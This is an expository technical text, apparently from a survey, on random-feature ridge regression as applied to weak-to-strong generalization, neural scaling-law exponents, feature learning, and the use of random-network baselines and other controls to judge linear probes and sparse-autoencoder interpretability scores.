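Developers increasingly train models on labels that other models produce. In experiments by Burns and colleagues in 2023, a GPT-4 model fine-tuned on a much weaker model's labels outperformed the weaker model. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* examines whether a student can also have a better scaling exponent than its teacher. The teacher is a random-feature model trained on n noisy labels, and the student is another random-feature model trained only on the teacher's predictions for new inputs.

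A student can improve on its teacher's exponent if the teacher's penalty is too small, but not if the teacher has the best penalty and enough features. For γ = r = ½ and a million samples, the best teacher uses about 100 eigenfunctions and has an error of about 0.0001, ignoring constants. A teacher that uses 63,000 eigenfunctions fits much more noise, and its error is about 0.06. A student with a million new inputs and a suitable penalty keeps only about the first 100 eigenfunctions of that teacher's predictions, which removes most of the noise and brings the error back to about 0.0001. This works even if the teacher's error doesn't fall at all as n grows.

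A second mechanism applies to teachers whose main error is not noise. It requires a target with r > ½ and a student with more features than the teacher, and it can work even with clean labels.

The result depends on the teacher being badly tuned, and retuning the teacher would give the same rate. "Weak" is also misleading in the noisy case, where the student has to use fewer eigenfunctions than the teacher. The GPT-4 experiment differs in an important way because GPT-4 had features from its own pretraining.

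### Comparison with measured networks

The table gives the model's exponents for r ≤ ½. The example uses the random target with variances j^(−4/3), so γ = ¾ and r = ⅛.

| Setting | Exponent for size | Exponent for data | Example: size, data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit, clean labels | 2r/γ | 2r/γ | 0.33, 0.33 |
| Best ridge penalty, noisy labels | 2r/γ | 2r/(2r + γ) | 0.33, 0.25 |
| One pass of gradient descent, clean labels | 2r/γ | 2r | 0.33, 0.25 |
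| Chinchilla | about 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.37 | |

The random-feature model gives additive power laws with exponents of similar size, and one choice of spectrum puts both exponents near the measured ones. But this is weak evidence, since γ and r are free to vary and nobody has measured them for a language model's initial kernel. Chinchilla's nearly equal exponents are also hard to interpret. Sous and Winer point out that if the exponents differed slightly, the best model size would still grow roughly as the square root of compute.

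The agreement is worse where γ and r have been measured. The values for two-class CIFAR-10 (γ ≈ 0.75 and r ≈ 0.04, from the section on feature counts) give exponents of about 0.11 for size and 0.08 for a single pass over the data. Bordelon and colleagues cite experiments on real data in which networks that learn features had larger compute exponents than the frozen-feature theory predicted.

Liu and Gore argue that the data's power laws do not set the exponents. They attribute the exponent for time, ⅓, to the softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities. When the correct distribution is concentrated on a few tokens, the gradients shrink as a power of time whatever the data's spectrum. They attribute the exponent for size to two terms in the loss. One is proportional to 1/width, because the network stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition), and the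 other is proportional to 1/depth, because the layers average out one another's errors. The number of parameters is about 12 × width² × depth, so doubling both width and depth multiplies the parameters by eight and halves both terms, which gives an exponent of ⅓.

In this account, changing the data changes the coefficients but not the exponents, whereas the random-feature account predicts that a steeper spectrum changes the exponents. The fits can't distinguish the two accounts, because all the fitted models were trained on broadly similar text. The Pythia models, which Liu and Gore also fitted, cover too narrow a range of sizes to test the width and depth terms well. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) finds both behaviours in a small model. The exponent for training time depends on the statistics of the data when there is no superposition, as in kernel theory, but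 not when there is.

### What changes when the features learn

With frozen features, the kernel at initialisation and the target together fix γ and r. For a given training method and level of label noise, these two numbers determine the exponents. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* cites accelerated algorithms, built for power-law spectra, that have provably better exponents. But training can't change γ or r while the features stay frozen, which is the main objection to using the model for networks that learn features.

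Bordelon and colleagues studied a model that removes part of this restriction. They started from the random-feature model and also trained the matrix that produces the features, as in a two-layer linear network. For hard targets, those with r < ½, which lie outside the initial kernel's function space, the exponent for training time rises from 2r to

4r/(1 + 2r).

For r = 0.14, the value measured for two-class MNIST, the exponent increases from 0.28 to 0.44. The exponent nearly doubles as r approaches zero, and it doesn't change for targets with r > ½.

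The difference comes from the size of the weights, because a two-layer model's output changes faster when its weights are larger. Fitting a hard target takes ever larger weights as training reaches eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues, so learning keeps accelerating. For an easier target, the weights level off and learning speeds up by only a constant factor.

The exponent for size is the same in both cases because of how Bordelon and colleagues built the model. Training can reweight the initial N features but can't create features outside their span. Without that restriction, a model with N = 1 could fit the target exactly, and there would be no scaling law in N. Experiments with nonlinear networks supported the predictions for training time. Feature learning improved the time exponent on hard targets, both for functions on a circle and for convolutional networks on images, but not on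 easier ones.

Two papers from 2026 study networks whose hidden weights can learn new directions. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* treats two-layer networks whose target combines functions of several hidden directions in the input. The network learns these directions one after another, with plateaus in the error between them, and this sequential learning also produces the scaling law.

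*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) studies a target that is a two-layer network whose number of hidden units is proportional to d. The importance of these units falls as a power law with exponent β > ½. When a student network is trained with the Adam optimiser, its error falls with its width N as N^(−(2β−1)) up to a critical width, then rises. Near the best width, the error falls with the number of training samples n, first as n^(−(1−1/(2β))) and later as 1/n. For β = 1, the error therefore falls as 1/N with width, and as n^(−1/2) and then 1/n with data.

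The first two of these exponents again match a tail sum. If the student recovers the k most important units, the rest contribute about k^(−(2β−1)) to the error, and n samples are enough to recover about n^(1/(2β)) units. The sum runs over the target's own hidden units, whereas in the random-feature model it runs over the eigenfunctions of a kernel fixed before training.

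## What does a successful linear probe show?

Researchers often study trained networks with a linear probe. They freeze a network, record its activations on many inputs and fit a linear readout that predicts some quantity, such as a word's part of speech or an object's position in an image. This is the same method as random-feature regression, except that the features come from a trained network instead of a random map. High accuracy on new inputs doesn't by itself show that the network learned to represent the quantity, because a readout from a wide enough random map can also be accurate. Researchers often draw that conclusion from accuracy anyway.

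### When accurate decoding comes free

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, turn this worry into a proposition. Take k quantities, each with norm at most B in the function space of a kernel, and random features that have this limiting kernel and never exceed C in size. If

N ≥ kC²B²/(εδ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ some readout predicts all k quantities with a total squared error of at most ε. The proof uses the sampling argument from the section on which functions a readout can reach. For one quantity of norm 1 and cosine features with C² = 2, 4,000 features give an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability. For a quantity of norm 10, the bound rises to 400,000.

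At realistic widths, a linear readout can learn only some quantities from random features. The norm B is small for smooth functions of a few input coordinates, but it can be infinite for a single neuron. With 30 random input bits and 768 random features that favour no bit, the counting bound implies that a readout captures on average at most 19% of the variance of a given three-bit product. A probe on 768 activations that decoded one such product almost perfectly would therefore be strong evidence that training had singled it out.

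### Predicting the features from the quantity

A probe uses whichever directions in the representation help it predict its target and ignores the rest. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests that take the rest into account.

- **Reverse prediction** fits the features from the quantities. The score is the share of the features' total variance that the best linear function of the quantities explains. Suppose two features equal two quantities of variance 1, and 1,000 other features have variance 0.1 and no correlation with them. Decoding is perfect, but the reverse score is 2/(2 + 100), or 2%.
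- **Spectral concentration** looks at the principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. For r independent quantities, it takes the top r components, rescales them to equal variance and averages the share of each that is linear in the quantities.
- **Transfer** fits the probe under one condition, such as one drawing style, and tests it under another.

Since r quantities span at most r dimensions, the reverse score can't exceed the share of variance in the top r components. Kutluozen and colleagues also report the score as a fraction of this ceiling. A network whose activations are a linear function of the quantities plus a small remainder does well on all three tests. High scores don't prove that a network has this kind of representation, although low scores rule it out. A quantity also scores low if the network stores it accurately but along a curve.

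To check the tests, Kutluozen and colleagues ran a simulation with two hidden quantities, uniform on a square. A frozen layer of 256 random cosines transformed them, and a two-layer ReLU network of adjustable width processed the result. They left this network random or trained it to report the two quantities, with or without weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. The random network decoded both quantities almost perfectly by a width of about 100. At width 1,024 the results were:

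| Network | Decoding | Reverse prediction | Spectral concentration | Decoding outside the training region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | about 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | about 1 | almost 1 |
| Random | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

A quantity in a low-variance direction needs a large readout weight. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it pushes the quantity into the directions where the activations vary most. The network trained without this penalty kept more unrelated variance, although it decoded the quantity equally well.

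Kutluozen and colleagues expected the random network's reverse score to approach zero with width, and they attribute the plateau near 0.2 to the ReLU network's finite width. The limiting kernel suggests instead that the score levels off because the total variance per feature and the part that is linear in the quantities both converge to constants as N grows. On the four corners from the opening section, the kernel gives x1 and x2 eigenvalues of 0.25 each and x1·x2 an eigenvalue of 0.09. With many random ReLU features, a probe decodes all three perfectly, but the reverse score is 0.25/0.59, or 42%, for x1 and 15% for x1·x2, however wide the layer is. In the simulation, a linear function of the two quantities explains 24.5% of the variance of the cosines, so a plateau near 0.2 is unsurprising.

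### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues tested probes on real networks, using 10,000 scenes they drew in each of two styles, underwater and Western. Every scene contained four people and two animals, and the probes predicted their 12 position coordinates. The main network was DINOv3-B/16, an image model trained without labels that represents each image as 768 numbers.

With a fixed ridge penalty, the decoding R² averaged 0.88 for the pretrained network and 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Much of this gap came from the penalty. The random features had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so the same penalty shrank their readout far more. Cross-validating the penalty raised the scores to 0.91 and 0.66. Most of the pretrained network's remaining advantage was on the small animals.

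The other tests separated the pretrained and random networks more clearly. The reverse score was about 0.19 for the pretrained network and 0.02 for the random one, and spectral concentration was 0.26 against 0.03. When the probe moved to the other style, the correlation between predicted and true positions, using the average over image patches, fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. But the pretrained network reached only about a third of its ceiling for reverse prediction. Larger DINOv3 models decoded the positions better, but the positions accounted for a smaller share of the models' variance.

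On other data, the random network sometimes had the higher reverse score. The table compares pretrained and random versions of DINOv3-B/16:

| Images | Decoding: pretrained, random | Reverse prediction: pretrained, random |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn scenes | 0.91, 0.66 | 0.19, 0.02 |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 0.39, 0.07 | 0.17, 0.07 |
| dSprites (simple shapes) | 0.42, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.61 |
| 3D Shapes (one object in a plain scene) | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.11, 0.67 |

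In images of one object on a plain background, position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels have a reverse score of 0.84, and a random network that stays close to its input inherits this structure without any training. Reverse prediction therefore measures how much of a representation a quantity accounts for, and only a comparison with a baseline can show whether training is responsible. The result also depends on how the quantities are encoded. On 3D Shapes, DINOv3's deficit in reverse prediction became a small advantage when Kutluozen and colleagues coded angles as plain numbers instead of as sine and cosine pairs.

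### Untrained language models

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) fitted classifiers to the hidden states of recurrent networks to predict each word's part of speech and its label in a much finer set of 1,327 grammatical categories. With all of the roughly 50,000 labelled sentences, an untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one on parts of speech and within 8 on the finer categories. With 1% of the labels, the untrained network did worse than every trained network and worse than a rule that gives each word its most common tag.

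Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifier was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. In support of this, classifiers identified neighbouring words better from the states of untrained networks than from those of any trained network. A random recurrent network keeps a scrambled record of its recent input, and a classifier can learn to use that record if it has enough labelled examples. Their classifiers had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which made memorising easier than for a linear probe.

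*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. It proposes a formal test that applies the same probe to B randomised copies of the network, counts how many score at least as well as the trained network, and takes (1 + count)/(B + 1) as the p-value. With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

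For movie-review sentiment, probes on every layer of the pretrained language model BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was distinguishable from the randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies. Each sentiment probe was trained on 900 sentences with 768 activations per sentence, which is close to the double-descent peak. The sentiment result may partly reflect a poor probe, so it doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

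An experiment on place names separated what the word embeddings contain from what later layers add. A probe predicting latitude and longitude from the embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small language model, reached an R² of about 0.45. Keeping the embeddings and randomising all later layers lowered R² to about 0.38 at the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. A researcher who compared the probe only with random guessing would have credited the whole score to the network's computation.

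### What a gap at small sample sizes shows

An untrained network that nearly matches a trained one doesn't make probing useless, because the share of a quantity that ridge regression keeps, nμ/(nμ + penalty), depends on the number of labels n as well as on the eigenvalue μ. Suppose the total penalty is 1, and training the network raises the eigenvalue of the probed quantity from 0.0001 to 0.01:

| Labelled examples, n | Kept with random features | Kept with trained features |
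|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 99.9% |

Probes on the trained and random networks perform similarly with 100,000 examples but very differently with 1,000. A large gap over a random baseline at small n is therefore good evidence that training made the quantity easier to find, which would also help a later layer or a downstream user with few labels. Zhang and Bowman's results fit this account. Similar performance at large n is weak evidence about whether training helped.

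The gap is still evidence only about the probed quantity and anything that correlates with it on the test data. It also requires a fair baseline, because an untuned penalty can create much of a gap, as the vision experiment showed. Some architectures also give strong random features. A probe on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, decoded positions in the drawn scenes slightly better with random weights than with pretrained ones, with an R² of 0.95 against 0.93.

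### Interpretability scores on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders are used to find interpretable directions without labels. They rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. In automated scoring, one language model describes the text that activates a latent, and a model then uses the description to judge which tokens activate it. A good score means the description predicts the activations.

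*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights, some of which kept the trained embeddings. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance, so the scoring did respond to structure in the input.

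The gap was wider in small models. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries contain more specific latents, which are easier to describe. The dictionary sizes support this. Each dictionary had 64 latents for every activation in a layer, or about 33,000 for the 70M model and 262,000 for the 6.9B model, so only the larger one has room for a latent for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Wider random layers also keep tokens further apart, since two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in 512 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. Latents that respond to single tokens are easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything.

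The trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens activated a latent. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, whereas in the random ones they stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier comparisons in which random models did worse. Interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. A chess concept such as a fork doesn't correspond to any single token.

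Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, found an even sharper difference between trained and randomly initialised models, using a method that fits no parameters. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or professions, they took about 50 example words and looked for activations whose sign was consistent across them. They found such activations for nearly every concept in four trained language models, but for only 0 to 11 concepts in randomly initialised models. The best activation in the randomly initialised models scored 0.60 to 0.68, about the same as random groups of 50 words score in trained models.

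The limiting kernel explains why random models fail this test. With random embeddings, "dog" is as unrelated to "cat" as it is to "Tuesday", so nothing the readout learns about one word carries over to another. A probe on a random network can memorise labels for its training words, but it can't generalise to new words from the words alone. Testing only on words that never appear in training is therefore a strict control for word-level quantities.

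An interpretability tool can also have random parts and still score almost as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model trained but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or held its directions close to their random start. These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits of the model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary autoencoders may train lazily. However, the baseline that held directions close to their start is less random than it sounds, because it only required a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting values. Such a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction in the model's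 2,304 dimensions.

### Random transformers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze all the internal layers of a random transformer and trained only its input embeddings and its unembedding, the linear map from the last layer to the next token. Training the unembedding alone is random-feature regression. The table gives median test accuracy for two-layer models of width 1,024:

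| Task | Everything trained | Embeddings and unembedding trained | Unembedding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Recall of a value from a list | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Addition of 10-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

On modular addition, the readout alone fitted 47.9% of the training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Random embeddings treat the numbers as unrelated symbols, so the similarity between two sums depends only on which numbers they share. Two different sums that share one number always have different answers, and the shared number gives almost no information about either answer.

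Training the embeddings gets around this because the output depends nonlinearly on them. Gradient descent can find inputs for which the frozen layers compute something useful. In modular addition, the learned embeddings arranged the numbers in circles, as they do in fully trained networks. On the recall task, the frozen attention layers showed the same kind of pattern found in trained models. So an attention pattern that looks like a learned mechanism doesn't prove that training shaped the attention weights.

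A partly trained transformer needs a lot of width. At width 16, it scored 1.3% on modular addition, while a fully trained one scored 97.2%. When memorising arbitrary facts, the partly trained model stored 0.4 bits per trained parameter, against 2.9 for the fully trained one. On simple children's stories, a partly trained model of width 512 predicted text about as well as a fully trained one of width 32. Zhong and Andreas found that partial training works best when the task needs only a few dimensions of the network's hidden state.

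Later theoretical work showed that trained embeddings aren't necessary in principle. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a fully random transformer reproduce a classical kernel estimator, which predicts by averaging known values with weights that depend on similarity.

### Choosing controls

Random-feature theory suggests several controls that rule out different explanations for a probe's success. The most direct is to probe a random network with the same architecture, using the same labels and a separately tuned penalty. Its width has to match, and several random draws are better than one, because the approximation error depends on both the width and the draw. Randomising all the weights tests whether training had any effect, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the later layers isolates what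 training those layers adds.

A report should also give the number of activations N and the number of samples n. If n is at most N, the probe's training accuracy is uninformative, and near n = N the double-descent peak can make its test accuracy misleadingly low. Plotting accuracy against n shows whether the trained network's probe beats the random network's when there are few samples. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) instead varies the size of the probe by keeping only the leading principal components of the activations. If accuracy stays high under heavy compression, the probe doesn't rely on a large number of parameters. The random networks on dSprites would still be a problem for this test, because much of their variance was already linear in the probed quantities.

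Training a probe on random labels tests how much it can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) assigns each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, and defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe on one layer of the language model ELMo matched the part-of-speech accuracy of a probe on a random representation but was much more selective.

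Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially on a random model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is a poor imitation of a language task because a lookup table solves it optimally.

A shuffled-label control can't replace a comparison with a randomly initialised network. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes that combine activations across many tokens predicted the final multiple-choice answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 88% accuracy, and probes trained on random labels did no better than chance. The paper concludes that the probes read out information and don't do extra computation. But a probe that computed the answer itself from random features would also do no better than chance if trained on random labels.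 The control rules out memorisation and leaks in the test set, but it doesn't show what training the network added.

### Does the network use the direction?

A quantity can be easy to decode, and even learned, without affecting what the network does. Testing whether it has an effect requires changing the activations. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which internal components produce a probe's score and which produce the model's output, then removes them. Removing the components that mattered only to the probe sharply lowered its score. This never changed the output in three of four settings, and changed it a quarter of the time in the fourth. Removing the components that mattered only to the output always changed the output and barely affected the probe's score.

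The direction a probe finds can also differ from the direction the network stores the quantity in. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives each quantity a representation vector, which the network adds to its activations when the quantity is present, and a probe vector, which reads it out. Accurate reading only requires each probe vector to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other quantities. A quantity's two vectors can therefore point in quite different directions, so an edit along the probe vector may fail even though the network uses the quantity.

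The same framework shows that a linear probe can fail even when the layer represents the quantity. Suppose a layer stores m quantities as directions, and at most k are present at once. A nonlinear decoder can recover them from about k·log(m/k) activations, but linear probes need at least about k²·log(m/k)/log k. For a million quantities with 20 present at once, ignoring constants, the nonlinear decoder needs about 220 activations and linear probes need about 1,400. If the number of activations is between these two, the network represents every quantity linearly, but no set of linear probes can read them all accurately.

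Removing a component can also give a false negative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units A and B and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output, because B still carries the input. But setting A to 1 when X = 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that the network uses A.
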